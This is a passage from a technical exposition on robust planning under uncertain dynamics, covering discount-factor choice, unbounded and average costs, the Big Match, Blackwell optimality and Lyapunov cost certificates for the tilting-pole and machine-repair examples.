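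This explains the direction of the effect much better than its size. With 10 states, 2 actions, $\gamma = 0.99$, 95% confidence and all 1,024 policies counted as possible, the bound is lowest at $\gamma_p = 0.9$ only when each state-action pair has about 10,900 observations. Even then the bound is 95, close to the largest possible loss of 100.

The effect also appears in experiments with far less data. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems of this size with $\gamma = 0.99$. For each problem, they drew 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes: 5, 10, 20 and 50 ten-step runs with random actions. In a typical problem, the loss fell and then rose as $\gamma_p$ increased. The best $\gamma_p$ grew with the amount of data but on average stayed below about 0.65.

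They found the same pattern in UCT, an algorithm that samples possible futures from an accurate simulator and builds a search tree from them. On a simulated rock-collecting task, an intermediate search depth always worked best, and the best depth grew as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

To choose $\gamma_p$ without knowing the true dynamics, they split the data into three parts, planned on two and evaluated the policy in a model fitted to the third. This did nearly as well as the best fixed $\gamma_p$ for every amount of data. The evaluation is biased, though, because a policy's cost is a nonlinear function of the transition probabilities, so errors in a model fitted to little data don't average out.

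Random problems favour short horizons. Each action leads to one of five random states out of ten, so the planner's first action hardly matters after a few steps. In the machine problem, however, the effects of a mistake are permanent. Suppose a repair that costs 2 now would prevent a breakdown that is otherwise certain at the next step. The breakdown has a discounted cost of 99 at $\gamma = 0.99$ but only 1 at $\gamma_p = 0.5$, so a planner using $\gamma_p$ skips the repair.

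Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reach a result that seems to conflict with the case for a smaller discount factor. They plan in the estimated model with the true $\gamma$, after adding a small random perturbation to the rewards, and need about

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

observations in total to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Apart from logarithmic factors, no method can guarantee the same accuracy for every problem with fewer. But the guarantee starts only at about $SA/(1-\gamma)$ observations, which is 2,000 for Jiang and colleagues' problems, and their datasets contained between 50 and 500. A smaller discount factor thus helped where no method can promise much in the worst case, on problems that were easier than the worst case.

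*POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to planners that face many related tasks. It estimates each task's model as a weighted average of that task's observed frequencies and the mean frequencies from earlier tasks. If the transition probabilities differ from their common centre by at most $\sigma$, and each state-action pair has $m$ observations, the weight on earlier tasks is close to $1/(\sigma^2 m + 1)$ after many tasks. For $\sigma = 0.1$, this is 0.95 with 5 observations and 0.67 with 50. The paper first reproduces the original experiment on a random problem with 10 states. Mixing the true average model into the estimate then lowered the loss and raised the best discount factor, so the paper proposes increasing $\gamma_p$ slowly as tasks accumulate.

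A planner may choose its policy with $\gamma_p$, but to get a cost bound it must still evaluate that policy's worst case with the true $\gamma$. With non-negative costs, the smaller discount factor always gives a lower number, which may not be a valid bound. Adding the first term of the formula would make it valid, but for $\gamma_p = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ that term is 90, when the total cost can be at most 100.

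### A finite bound on an unstable system

Suppose the controller of the pole pushes too weakly, with $u = -0.15x$. The next tilt is $(a - 0.15)x$. Under the nominal coefficient of 1.1, the tilt shrinks by 5% per step, but under $a = 1.2$ it grows by 5% per step and the pole never comes upright. Starting from $x = 1$, the worst-case discounted cost is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,1.05^{2t} = \frac{1}{1-1.1025\,\gamma} \quad\text{if } \gamma < \frac{1}{1.1025}\approx 0.907.$$

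For $\gamma = 0.9$ this bound is about 129. It is finite and exact, even though the system's tilt exceeds 130 after 100 steps. Half of the total comes after step 89, when the tilt is already about 77 times its initial value.

A small change in the discount factor can greatly change the worst-case cost, which is about 447 at $\gamma = 0.905$, more than 30,000 at $\gamma = 0.907$ and infinite at $\gamma = 0.908$. One could not predict this from the nominal model's cost, which is only 5.3 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

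A finite discounted bound therefore does not certify stability. A discounted bound $B$ on the uncapped cost implies only one thing about the state, that $\gamma^t x_t^2 \le B$ at every step. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this still allows the tilt to grow by 5.4% per step forever. Capping the stage cost at 100, its value at a tilt of 10, makes this worse because the discounted cost is then finite for every $\gamma < 1$, however fast the tilt grows.

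A sufficiently small discounted cost does prove stability. Suppose that at every state the worst-case cost-to-go $V(x)$ is at most $K$ times the current stage cost. Since the stage cost plus $\gamma$ times the next cost-to-go is at most $V(x)$, the next cost-to-go is at most

$$\frac{1-1/K}{\gamma}\,V(x),$$

which is a fixed fraction of $V(x)$ whenever $K < 1/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the limit is 10. The weak controller has $K = 129$ and fails, while the earlier controller with $u = -0.6x$ has $K = 1.48$ and passes.

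### Replacing the limit on the stage cost

With unbounded stage costs, the ordinary contraction argument fails because two guesses at the cost-to-go can differ by an unlimited amount. The remedy is to measure differences relative to a weight $w(x)$ that grows with the state. We need constants $C$ and $\beta$ such that, for every state, every action considered and every model in the set,

$$c(x,u) \le C\,w(x), \qquad \mathbb{E}[w(x')] \le \beta\,w(x), \qquad \gamma\beta < 1,$$

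where $x'$ is the next state. The weight may thus grow from step to step, but more slowly than the discount factor shrinks it. If two guesses differ by at most $d\,w(x)$, then after one application of the robust Bellman operator they differ by at most $\gamma\beta d\,w(x)$. The operator is again a contraction, with factor $\gamma\beta$, and

$$V^*(x) \le \frac{C\,w(x)}{1-\gamma\beta}.$$

Bounded costs are the special case with $w = 1$ and $\beta = 1$. For the pole with the weak controller, we can take $w(x) = x^2$ if we exclude the upright position, where all costs are zero. Then $C = 1$ and $\beta = 1.1025$, so the condition is $\gamma < 0.907$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is $129x^2$, which equals the exact worst case.

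Truncation still works, but the tail after $T$ steps now shrinks like $(\gamma\beta)^T$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, reducing the tail to 1% of the total bound takes 592 steps for this controller, compared with 44 when the stage cost has a fixed limit.

The condition is stricter when the planner is choosing among actions. If it can push with up to $0.15|x|$ in either direction, a push in the wrong direction can multiply the tilt by 1.35. The operator that minimises over all these pushes then satisfies the condition only for $\gamma$ below about 0.55. If a valid bound is enough, the planner can avoid this restriction by fixing a policy first and checking the condition only for that policy's actions. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the condition becomes $\beta < 1$, so the weight must shrink at every step under every model in the set.

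## Infinite horizon without discounting, finitely many states: what breaks

*Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) points out that planners often introduce a discount factor only to make their algorithms converge. The factor may have no meaning in the problem itself. Without discounting, the total cost of an endless run is usually infinite, so the planner bounds the average cost per step instead. If every stage cost is between 0 and 1, so is the average, but a tiny change in the dynamics can move it from one end of that range to the other.

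### A small error with a large effect

Take the machine that costs 1 per step once it breaks and never works again. If its breakdown probability $p$ is exactly 0, it works forever and its average cost is 0. If $p$ is positive, however small, the machine breaks sooner or later with probability 1 and costs 1 at every step from then on, so its average cost is 1. Over any fixed number of steps, however, the cost changes smoothly with $p$:

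| Breakdown probability | Average over 50 steps | Over 10,000 steps | Over a million steps | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.995 | 1.00 | 1 |

More data don't lower the worst-case average cost. However long the records run without a breakdown, the confidence interval for $p$ extends a little above 0, so that cost remains 1. The bound is correct, but the owner learns from it only that the machine will break some day, while the finite-horizon bounds still limit how soon.

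Now suppose that a broken machine gets repaired with probability $r = 0.1$ per step. In the long run, breakdowns and repairs must be equally frequent. If $g$ is the share of time the machine is broken, then $p(1-g) = rg$, so

$$g = \frac{p}{p+0.1}.$$

The average cost rises from 0.091 at $p = 0.01$ to 0.167 at $p = 0.02$, and it falls smoothly to 0 as $p$ does. Near $p = 0$, it grows by $1/r$ times the increase in $p$. The average cost is therefore more sensitive to $p$ when repairs are rarer, and the jump appears at $r = 0$.

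The repair probability therefore needs as much care as the breakdown probability. If it can be as low as 0.09, the worst-case average rises from 0.167 to 0.182. If the set allows $r = 0$, the average goes back to 1. A single recorded repair proves that $r$ is not exactly 0, and the exact binomial interval then excludes 0, but an L1 ball of radius 0.2 around an observed frequency of 0.1 still contains it.

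### Which states the system can still reach

Under a fixed policy and model, a closed recurrent class is a set of states that the system can't leave once it enters, and in which it keeps returning to every state. The chain of states is unichain if it has only one such class. Any other states are transient, so the system eventually stops visiting them.

In a unichain system, the long-run share of time in each state doesn't depend on the starting state. These shares also change continuously with the transition probabilities as long as the system stays unichain, because they are the only solution of balance equations whose coefficients are those probabilities. The unrepaired machine is unichain for every $p > 0$, with "broken" as its only recurrent class, but at $p = 0$ "working" becomes a second recurrent class and the average cost jumps. The repaired machine has one recurrent class even at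 $p = 0$, so its average cost doesn't jump.

Requiring every policy to give a unichain system is often too restrictive. *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* (Wang and Si, 2025) describes one server and two queues, each with room for two customers and at most one arrival per step. If the server always works on the first queue, that queue ends up empty and the other stays full. If it always works on the second, the reverse happens. If it always works on the shorter queue, it can get stuck in either situation depending on how the run began, so this policy does not give a unichain system.

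But the planner can leave either situation by switching queues. A model is communicating if, for every pair of states, some policy leads from one to the other. A weakly communicating model may also have states that are transient under every policy. In the example, the state with both queues full is one of these, because the server always removes a customer after new ones arrive.

For a single known model, weak communication guarantees that the lowest achievable average cost is the same from every starting state. The planner can first travel to the part of the system where this cost is achieved, and because the trip has a finite expected length, its cost does not affect the long-run average.

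### What discounting provided

With a discount factor $\gamma < 1$, the robust Bellman operator brings any two guesses at the cost-to-go closer together. With $\gamma = 1$, adding a constant to a guess adds the same constant to the operator's output, so two guesses that differ by a constant stay the same distance apart in any norm. Satheesh, Sathish and colleagues (2025), in *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs*, name this as a main difficulty of the average-cost problem.

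The remedy is to ignore any constant added to every state's value and compare only the differences between states. Satheesh and colleagues use a measure of this type that shrinks, assuming that every policy under every model can reach all states from all others and doesn't cycle with a fixed period. For the repaired machine, each application of the operator reduces an error in the difference between "broken" and "working" by at least 10%. When $p = 0.02$, the difference converges to $1/0.12$, or about 8.3, which is how much more a run costs in total if it starts broken.

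The average cost may also depend on the starting state. For example, the unrepaired machine with $p = 0$ has an average cost of 0 if it starts working and 1 if it starts broken.

There may even be no worst model, and Grand-Clément and colleagues note that earlier work overlooked this possibility. Suppose a system starts in a state that costs nothing. At each step it moves with probability $p$ to a trap that costs 1 per step forever, and with probability $p^2$ to a trap that costs nothing, and otherwise it stays put. If $p$ is positive, the system ends in the costly trap with probability $1/(1+p)$, which approaches 1 as $p$ shrinks. At $p = 0$ it never leaves the start, so its average cost is 0. The expected average cost can therefore be arbitrarily close to 1, but no $p$ makes it equal to 1. The lowest valid bound is still 1. Wang and Si (2026) prove that a worst model does exist if the set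 of models is closed and bounded and every model in it is weakly communicating, a condition that the two traps violate.

Whether a stationary policy still suffices depends on the shape of the uncertainty set. For (s,a)-rectangular sets, Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that some stationary, deterministic policy attains the lowest worst-case average cost. For s-rectangular sets, there may be no optimal policy at all.

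### The Big Match

The standard example of this failure is an old game called the Big Match, which Grand-Clément and colleagues adapt to uncertain dynamics. At each step the adversary secretly chooses heads or tails while the planner chooses to wait or to commit. In terms of costs, the outcomes are:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Pay 0, play again | Pay 1, play again |
| Commit | Pay 1 at every step forever | Pay 0 at every step forever |

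In a decision process, heads and tails become two sets of transition probabilities, and each set determines what happens after both waiting and committing. The adversary can choose either set or a mixture of the two, but it can't choose tails for waiting and heads for committing. That combination would make every policy cost 1.

Every stationary policy commits with some fixed probability $y$ at each step. If $y = 0$, the planner always waits, and an adversary who always chooses tails makes it incur a cost of 1 per step. If $y$ is positive and the adversary always chooses heads, the planner waits at no cost for fewer than $1/y$ steps on average, then commits and incurs a cost of 1 per step forever. The worst-case average cost of every stationary policy is therefore 1, the highest possible.

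A planner that may treat the first step differently can do much better against a fixed adversary. At step 0 it tosses a fair coin to decide whether to commit at once or wait forever. If the adversary chooses tails with a fixed probability $q$, committing costs $1-q$ per step on average and waiting costs $q$, so the expected average cost is $1/2$ for every $q$. No policy can guarantee less, because at $q = 1/2$ every policy costs $1/2$.

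An adversary who can change its choice defeats the coin toss by choosing heads at step 0 and tails afterwards. David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson showed in 1968 that a planner with memory can still get as close to $1/2$ as it likes, though it can never reach it. The planner picks a whole number $N$ and keeps track of $k$, the number of heads so far minus the number of tails. It commits with probability

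$$\frac{1}{(N+k+1)^2},$$

which rises each time waiting has cost it something. The worst-case average cost is then $\frac12 + \frac{1}{2(N+1)}$, or 0.55 for $N = 9$.

### An equation for the average cost

For many problems a recursion still gives the worst-case average cost. Wang and Si study the robust Bellman equation with a constant gain, where "gain" is the usual word for the long-run average. In terms of costs, we look for a number $\alpha$ and a function $h$ such that at every state

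$$h(s) + \alpha = \min_{\phi}\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}_s}\mathbb{E}_{\phi,p}\left[c(s,u) + h(s')\right].$$

Here $\phi$ gives the probability of each action $u$, and $\mathcal{P}_s$ contains the transition distributions that the adversary can choose at $s$. The number $\alpha$ is the average cost, and $h$ measures the extra cost of starting in one state rather than another.

To see why a solution gives a bound, suppose the planner uses the minimising $\phi$ at each state. Under any choice by the adversary, the expected cost of a step is at most $\alpha + h(s) - \mathbb{E}[h(s')]$. When we add this up over $H$ steps, the terms in $h$ cancel except for the first and the last, so

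$$J_H \le \alpha H + h(s_0) - \mathbb{E}[h(s_H)] \le \alpha H + \left(\max_s h(s) - \min_s h(s)\right).$$

This holds for every $H$ at once, even if the adversary changes the dynamics at each step. For the repaired machine, $\alpha = 1/6$ and $h$ is 8.3 higher when the machine is broken. The total cost over 50 steps from a working machine is therefore at most 8.3, and the exact worst case is 6.9.

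Wang and Si prove that if the equation has a solution, $\alpha$ is the lowest worst-case average cost from every starting state. The result covers stationary policies against either kind of adversary and policies with memory against a time-varying adversary, but not policies with memory against a fixed adversary. A stationary policy that comes within $\epsilon$ of the minimum at every state has a worst-case average cost within $\epsilon$ of $\alpha$.

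The equation has a solution exactly when the discounted costs-to-go of different states stay within a fixed distance of each other as $\gamma$ approaches 1. In the Big Match, the discounted costs-to-go of the two outcomes of committing differ by $1/(1-\gamma)$, which grows without limit, so the equation has no solution.

Because that test requires solving a family of discounted problems, Wang and Si give conditions that a designer can check from the possible transitions. Each condition concerns only one side of the game. The planner chooses from a set of action distributions, and this set may exclude randomised choices. Below, "compact" means that the sets are closed and bounded.

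| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| For every stationary policy, the adversary's choices make the system weakly communicating; both sides' sets are compact | The equation has a solution |
| Under every model, the planner's choices make the system weakly communicating; both sides' sets are compact | The equation with min and max exchanged has a solution |
| The second condition holds, and both sides' sets are also convex | The same solution satisfies both equations |
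| The second condition holds, the adversary chooses separately for each action, and the planner may use deterministic actions | The same solution satisfies both equations |

If the system is fully communicating, the first result requires only the planner's set to be compact, and the second requires only the adversary's.

The first condition is easy to satisfy with sets built from data. An L1 ball with a positive radius contains distributions that give every next state some probability, so for any policy the adversary can choose a model in which all states reach each other. A solution then exists, but the bound may be useless. If the balls are large enough to allow a repair probability of 0, the equation for the machine has the solution $\alpha = 1$.

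The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The unrepaired machine with $p$ between 0 and 0.02 violates both, because at $p = 0$ it never leaves the working state. The equation still has a solution, with $\alpha = 1$ and a difference of 50 between the two states.

### When memory beats the equation

Wang and Si's main theorem leaves out the case where learning is worthwhile. Their example, restated in costs, is the earlier one with a good action, a bad action and two possible models, except that each visit to the start state costs 0.5.

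The best stationary policy still tosses a coin at every visit, so the equation gives $\alpha = 0.5$. A planner with memory learns the model on the first visit. The system then alternates between the start and the good state, so its average cost is 0.25.

Exchanging the minimum and the maximum in the equation gives this lower value. In the exchanged equation, the planner chooses after seeing the adversary's distribution, as a planner who has learned the model does. Wang and Si prove that if every model is weakly communicating, a planner with memory can achieve the exchanged value against a fixed adversary, because the cost of learning vanishes from the average. If both equations have solutions, the difference between the two values of $\alpha$ is how much memory lowers the average cost, here 0.25 per step.

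As with a finite horizon, the difference disappears if the set also contains the mixtures of the two models and the planner can randomise. In either case, the original $\alpha$ is a valid bound against a fixed adversary, though it may be higher than necessary.

### Coupled sets and learning

If the probabilities at different states depend on each other, no state-by-state equation gives the exact worst case. For the average cost against a fixed adversary, Wang and Si (2026) use regret instead of such an equation. Let $\alpha_P$ be the lowest average cost achievable by a planner that knows the model is $P$. A policy's regret after $T$ steps is its expected total cost minus $\alpha_P T$. If the regret grows more slowly than $T$ under every model in the set, the policy has the lowest possible worst-case average cost.

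Regret divided by $T$ goes to zero, so the policy's average cost under each $P$ is $\alpha_P$, and its worst-case average cost is the largest $\alpha_P$ over all $P$ in the set. No other policy can guarantee less, because even a planner who knows $P$ has an average cost of at least $\alpha_P$. This proof doesn't treat states separately, so coupling between them doesn't affect the result.

Many learning algorithms have regret of order $\sqrt T$ on weakly communicating models, but their guarantees usually hold only with high probability and for a run of known length. Wang and Si remove both restrictions by restarting the algorithm in epochs that double in length. In an epoch of $T$ steps, they set the failure probability to $1/\sqrt T$. A failure adds at most $T$ to the regret, so failures add at most $\sqrt T$ to that epoch's expected regret.

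Without the weak communication assumption, worst-case regret can grow linearly with the number of steps. Suppose the planner makes a single choice between two actions. One leads to a state that costs 0 per step forever, the other leads to a state that costs 1 per step forever, and two models disagree about which is which. A planner that knew the model would have zero long-run cost. A planner that doesn't know it will choose wrongly with probability at least $1/2$ under one of the models, and it can't leave the state it reaches. Its expected regret under that model is therefore at least half the number of steps.

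A planner can run a learning algorithm without computing the worst case. But to state a bound, it must find the largest $\alpha_P$ in the set, and the theorem doesn't make that search easier.

### Poor performance that the average hides

A policy can have an optimal average cost and still incur a very high cost at the start. For example, a policy that incurs a cost of 1 per step for the first million steps and 0 afterwards has an average cost of 0. Wang and Si also construct policies whose wasted cost never stops growing. With a single state and two actions, one with cost 0 and the other with cost 1, the planner can take the costly action in ever longer blocks. The average is optimal as long as the share of costly steps goes to zero, but the total waste can grow almost as fast as the number of steps.

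Learning algorithms have a milder form of this problem because they have to keep exploring. With regret of order $\sqrt T$, their total excess cost can grow without limit even under the worst model.

The planner that tests a candidate worst model and starts learning only if the data reject it avoids this growth. It rejects the candidate when a weighted mixture of all other transition probabilities gives the observed transitions a likelihood at least $1/\rho$ times as high as the candidate does. If the candidate is correct, the chance of ever rejecting it is at most $\rho$. If the behaviour under the current policy differs from what the candidate predicts, the expected time to detect this grows only with $\ln(1/\rho)$, so the planner can make false alarms very rare without delaying detection much.

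Wang and Si use epochs of $2^j$ steps and set $\rho_j = 2^{-\zeta j}$ in the $j$-th, with $\zeta > 1$. Let $D$ be the largest difference in $h$ between two states under the candidate model and its best policy. Under that model, the expected total cost exceeds $\alpha T$ by at most

$$\frac{2^\zeta}{2^\zeta-1}\,D + \frac{1}{2^{\zeta-1}-1}.$$

The first term is there because the cost of each uninterrupted stretch with the right policy can exceed its share by $D$, and false alarms create a few extra stretches. The second term covers the rest of an epoch after a false alarm, when the learning algorithm may incur up to 1 in excess cost per step. With $\zeta = 3$ and the repaired machine's $D$ of 8.3, the excess is at most 9.9 however long the run lasts.

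The theorem assumes that only one model attains the worst average cost and that the test can tell it apart from the others. Under any other model, the planner's total cost eventually falls below $\alpha T$, because it learns to achieve an average cost below $\alpha$. But the theorem doesn't limit how far above $\alpha T$ the total cost can rise before then. Someone who needs a limit at a particular step under every model still has to compute a finite-horizon bound.

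### Total cost until a goal is reached

Some tasks, such as delivering a package or repairing a machine, have no fixed length but do end. For these tasks, we want to bound the total cost until the system reaches a goal state, after which the cost is zero. Suppose every step before the goal costs at least some fixed positive amount. Then the worst-case total cost is infinite if any model in the set gives the policy a positive chance of never reaching the goal, even a one-in-a-million chance that a delivery robot falls into a pit and can't get out.

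The bound for the broken machine again depends on rare transitions. If the machine is repaired with probability $r$ per step, its owner pays $1/r$ on average before it works again. The bound is therefore 11.1 if $r$ is at least 0.09, but there is no finite bound if $r$ may be 0.

The expected total cost has a finite bound if, under the policy, the system reaches the goal from every state within $N$ steps with probability at least $\rho > 0$, whatever the adversary does. The expected number of $N$-step blocks is then at most $1/\rho$, so the expected total cost is at most $c_{\max}N/\rho$. For $N = 5$, $\rho = 0.2$ and costs of at most 1 per step, the bound is 25.

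To get a tighter bound, the planner can look for a non-negative function $V$ that is 0 at the goal and satisfies

$$V(s) \ge c(s,\pi(s)) + \max_{p}\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')$$

everywhere else. Adding up the inequality along a run shows that the expected total cost from $s$ is at most $V(s)$. With discounting, a planner can get a valid bound by starting the recursion from $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and stopping early, but at $\gamma = 1$ that starting value is infinite.

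As in the discounted problem with unbounded costs, we can use weights. Let the weight $w(s)$ be the worst-case expected number of steps to the goal, and suppose it never exceeds $w_{\max}$. After one step, the expected weight is at most $w(s) - 1$, which is at most $(1 - 1/w_{\max})\,w(s)$. The recursion for this policy is therefore a contraction even without discounting. For a repair probability of exactly 0.1, $w_{\max}$ is 10 and the error falls by 10% per application, as it would with a discount factor of 0.9.

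Learning during the run can't remove the danger of an irreversible mistake. If the goal is the zero-cost state in Wang and Si's single-decision example, the right action reaches it in one step under either model. But every policy has at least a 50% chance of missing the goal under one of the two models, so the lowest worst-case total cost is infinite, although a planner who knew the model would incur the cost of only one step.

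When reaching the goal can't be guaranteed, a designer can assign a fixed cost to never reaching it. If getting stuck costs 10,000 and has a probability of at most one in a million, it adds at most 0.01 to the bound. This cost must come from the application, for example from the cost of sending someone to fetch the robot. A discount factor also sets such a cost implicitly. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a cost of 1 per step, never reaching the goal costs 100.

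### Discount factors close to 1

A natural idea is to avoid all these difficulties by solving the discounted problem with $\gamma$ close to 1. To compare it with an average, we multiply the discounted cost by $1-\gamma$. For the repaired machine with $p$ at most 0.02, the worst case is then:

| $\gamma$ | Starting with a working machine | Starting with a broken machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.087 | 0.567 |
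| 0.99 | 0.154 | 0.231 |
| 0.999 | 0.165 | 0.174 |
| Average cost | 0.167 | 0.167 |

The two columns bracket the average. This is true in general for a fixed stationary policy and a rectangular set. If $V_\gamma$ is the policy's worst-case discounted cost, each step costs at most $V_\gamma(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_\gamma(s')]$ in expectation, and adding this up gives

$$J_H \le H(1-\gamma)\max_s V_\gamma(s) + \left(\max_s V_\gamma(s) - \min_s V_\gamma(s)\right).$$

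The worst-case average cost is therefore at most $1-\gamma$ times the highest discounted cost of any state. Using the discounted cost from the actual starting state instead can underestimate the average cost. For the unrepaired machine at $\gamma = 0.99$, this calculation gives 0.664 if the machine is working at the start, but the average cost is 1. If the true $p$ is 0.0001, it gives 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.5 at $\gamma = 0.9999$. No single discount factor is close enough to 1 to make the calculation accurate for every positive $p$.

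Often the planner needs only the right policy. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor above some threshold. In the earlier example, a fix that costs 2 prevents an otherwise certain breakdown. The breakdown costs $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so the fix is worthwhile for every $\gamma$ above $2/3$. If the fix is permanent, the threshold moves closer to 1 as the breakdown becomes rarer. It is about 0.993 when the probability of breakdown is 0.0001 per step, and about 0.9993 when it is one in a million.

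With a single known model and finitely many states and actions, a Blackwell optimal policy always exists, and it also has the lowest average cost. Blackwell optimality is a stricter standard than average cost, because a one-time cost of any finite size leaves the long-run average unchanged. Above some threshold discount factor, every optimal policy for the discounted problem is Blackwell optimal. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) derives a general upper bound on this threshold, including for some robust problems. A planner can choose a discount factor above that bound and solve the discounted problem to get a policy that also minimizes average cost.

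With uncertain dynamics, whether a Blackwell optimal policy exists depends on the shape of the uncertainty set. Grand-Clément and colleagues show that one may not exist for (s,a)-rectangular sets, because the best policy can keep changing as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Their counterexample needs an unusual set, however, and a stationary, deterministic Blackwell optimal policy always exists for sets described by simple enough functions, which include the usual L1, Kullback–Leibler and Wasserstein balls. Even without that condition, some stationary policy comes within any chosen $\epsilon$ per step of the discounted optimum once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. The policies with this property are exactly those with the lowest worst-case average cost.

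For s-rectangular sets, solving the discounted problem can give the correct optimal average cost but a policy that does not achieve it. In the Big Match, the best discounted policy commits with probability $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$ at each step. Its worst-case discounted cost, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, is exactly $1/2$ for every $\gamma$, and $1/2$ is also the best average cost a planner can guarantee against a fixed adversary. But the policy is stationary, so its worst-case average cost is 1. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999 only postpones the expected commitment from about step 100 to about step 1,000.

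## Infinite horizon without discounting, continuous states: certificates that hold forever

Without discounting, a policy's total cost is finite only if the stage cost falls to zero quickly enough under every model in the uncertainty set. For the pole, with $a$ between 1.0 and 1.2 and a starting tilt of 1, the nominal model predicts a total cost of 10.3 under the weak feedback $u = -0.15x$. But if $a = 1.2$, the tilt grows by 5% per step, and the cost is 16 over 10 steps and about 170,000 over 100 steps. Over an infinite horizon, the total is infinite for every $a$ from 1.15 upwards.

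With $u = -0.6x$, the worst-case total is 1.5625. We can prove this without simulating or summing any run, and the same kind of proof works for systems too complicated to sum by hand.

### Lyapunov functions as cost bounds

Suppose that, under the stronger feedback, the worst total cost from tilt $x$ is $Px^2$ for some number $P$. The current step costs $x^2$. The next tilt is at most $0.6|x|$, so the remaining cost is at most $0.36Px^2$. So $P = 1 + 0.36P$, which gives $P = 1.5625$. For the weak feedback, the equation is $P = 1 + 1.1025P$, which has no positive solution.

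More generally, a Lyapunov function is a non-negative function $V$ of the state that falls at every step by at least the stage cost, whichever model is true:

$$V(f(x,\pi(x))) \le V(x) - c(x,\pi(x)) \quad\text{for every } x \text{ and every } f \in \mathcal{P}.$$

If the planner finds such a function, $V(x_0)$ is an upper bound on the policy's worst-case total cost over an infinite horizon. As in the tasks with a goal state, we add up the inequality along a run, and the intermediate values of $V$ cancel:

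$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} c(x_t,u_t) \le V(x_0) - V(x_H) \le V(x_0).$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $H$, so the infinite sum obeys the same bound.

Each step of the proof may use a different $f$, so the bound also covers an adversary that changes the dynamics during the run. Conversely, if the policy's worst-case cost against that adversary is finite from every state, then this cost, as a function of the starting state, is a Lyapunov function. The best bound therefore equals the worst-case cost when $V$ may be any function. Any gap between them comes from restricting $V$ to functions that a computer can search.

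### Computing a certificate from data

For linear systems $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$, the usual choice is a quadratic function $V(x) = x^\top P x$ and a linear feedback $u = Fx$. If the stage cost is $x^\top Q x + u^\top R u$, with weight matrices $Q$ and $R$, the Lyapunov condition becomes

$$(A+BF)^\top P(A+BF) - P + Q + F^\top R F \preceq 0 \quad\text{for every } (A,B) \text{ in the set}.$$

The sign $\preceq 0$ means that multiplying the matrix by $x^\top$ on the left and $x$ on the right never gives a positive number. The condition is hard to use directly because the unknowns $P$ and $F$ multiply each other and it has to hold for infinitely many pairs $(A,B)$.

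A change of variables removes the products. Let $\gamma$ be an upper bound on $x_t^\top P x_t$ at the current state, and let $H = \gamma P^{-1}$ and $L = FH$. Taking a Schur complement then turns the condition into one on a larger matrix in which the unknowns appear only linearly. Minimising $\gamma$ under such conditions is a semidefinite program, which is convex and has efficient solvers.

The 1996 method of Kothare and colleagues covers the infinitely many models by starting from a set with finitely many corners. The rewritten condition is linear in $A$ and $B$, so imposing it at the corners is enough. For the pole, that means checking only $a = 1.0$ and $a = 1.2$.

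Xie and colleagues start from recorded transitions of a linear system, whose uncertainty set has no convenient list of corners. They use the weighted sum of data inequalities described earlier under set membership. The pole shows how a weight proves the bound. Its one record, a move from 1 to 1.1 with a gust of at most 0.1, means that $0.01 - (a-1.1)^2 \ge 0$. For the feedback $u = -0.6x$ and $P = 1.5625$,

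$$P - 1 - P(a-0.6)^2 = 9.375\left[0.01 - (a-1.1)^2\right] + 7.8125\,(a-1.2)^2.$$

The left side is the decrease in $V$ at tilt 1 minus the stage cost. The right side is non-negative for every $a$ that fits the record, so $V$ falls by at least the stage cost for all of them. The number 9.375 is the weight on the record, and the solver searches for the weights, $P$ and the feedback together.

The solver returns the cost bound $\gamma$, along with $H$, $L$ and the weights. The planner then computes the feedback $F = LH^{-1}$ and the function $P = \gamma H^{-1}$. Letting the solver choose the pole's gain as well gives a gain of 1.1 and lowers the bound from 1.5625 to 1.01.

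The solver may also report that no solution exists. If the pole's only record had started from a tilt of 0.1, gusts of the same size would leave $a$ anywhere in an interval of width 2. No single gain $k$ keeps $|a-k|$ below 1 for every $a$ in that interval, so the program has no solution until the planner collects more informative data.

The guarantee assumes linear, constant dynamics, measurements of the full state, and noise that never exceeds a known limit. The predictions leave out future noise, so $\gamma$ bounds only the cost of a run without noise. Xie and colleagues deal with the noise separately.

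### What one quadratic function and one gain give away

Using one Lyapunov function for the whole set can fail even when every model in the set is stable. Suppose a system has two state components and no control. The next state is $(1.5x_2, 0)$ under one model and $(0, 1.5x_1)$ under another, and the set contains all mixtures of the two. If one model holds for the whole run, the state decays to zero, and the total cost starting from $(1,0)$ with stage cost $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ is at most 3.25. But an adversary that alternates between the two models can make the state grow by 50% at every step. A Lyapunov function for the whole set would bound the cost against this adversary too, so none exists, quadratic or otherwise. A designer who is sure that the dynamics stay constant can split the set, as with tubes, find a function for each piece, and use the largest of their values at the starting state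 as the bound.

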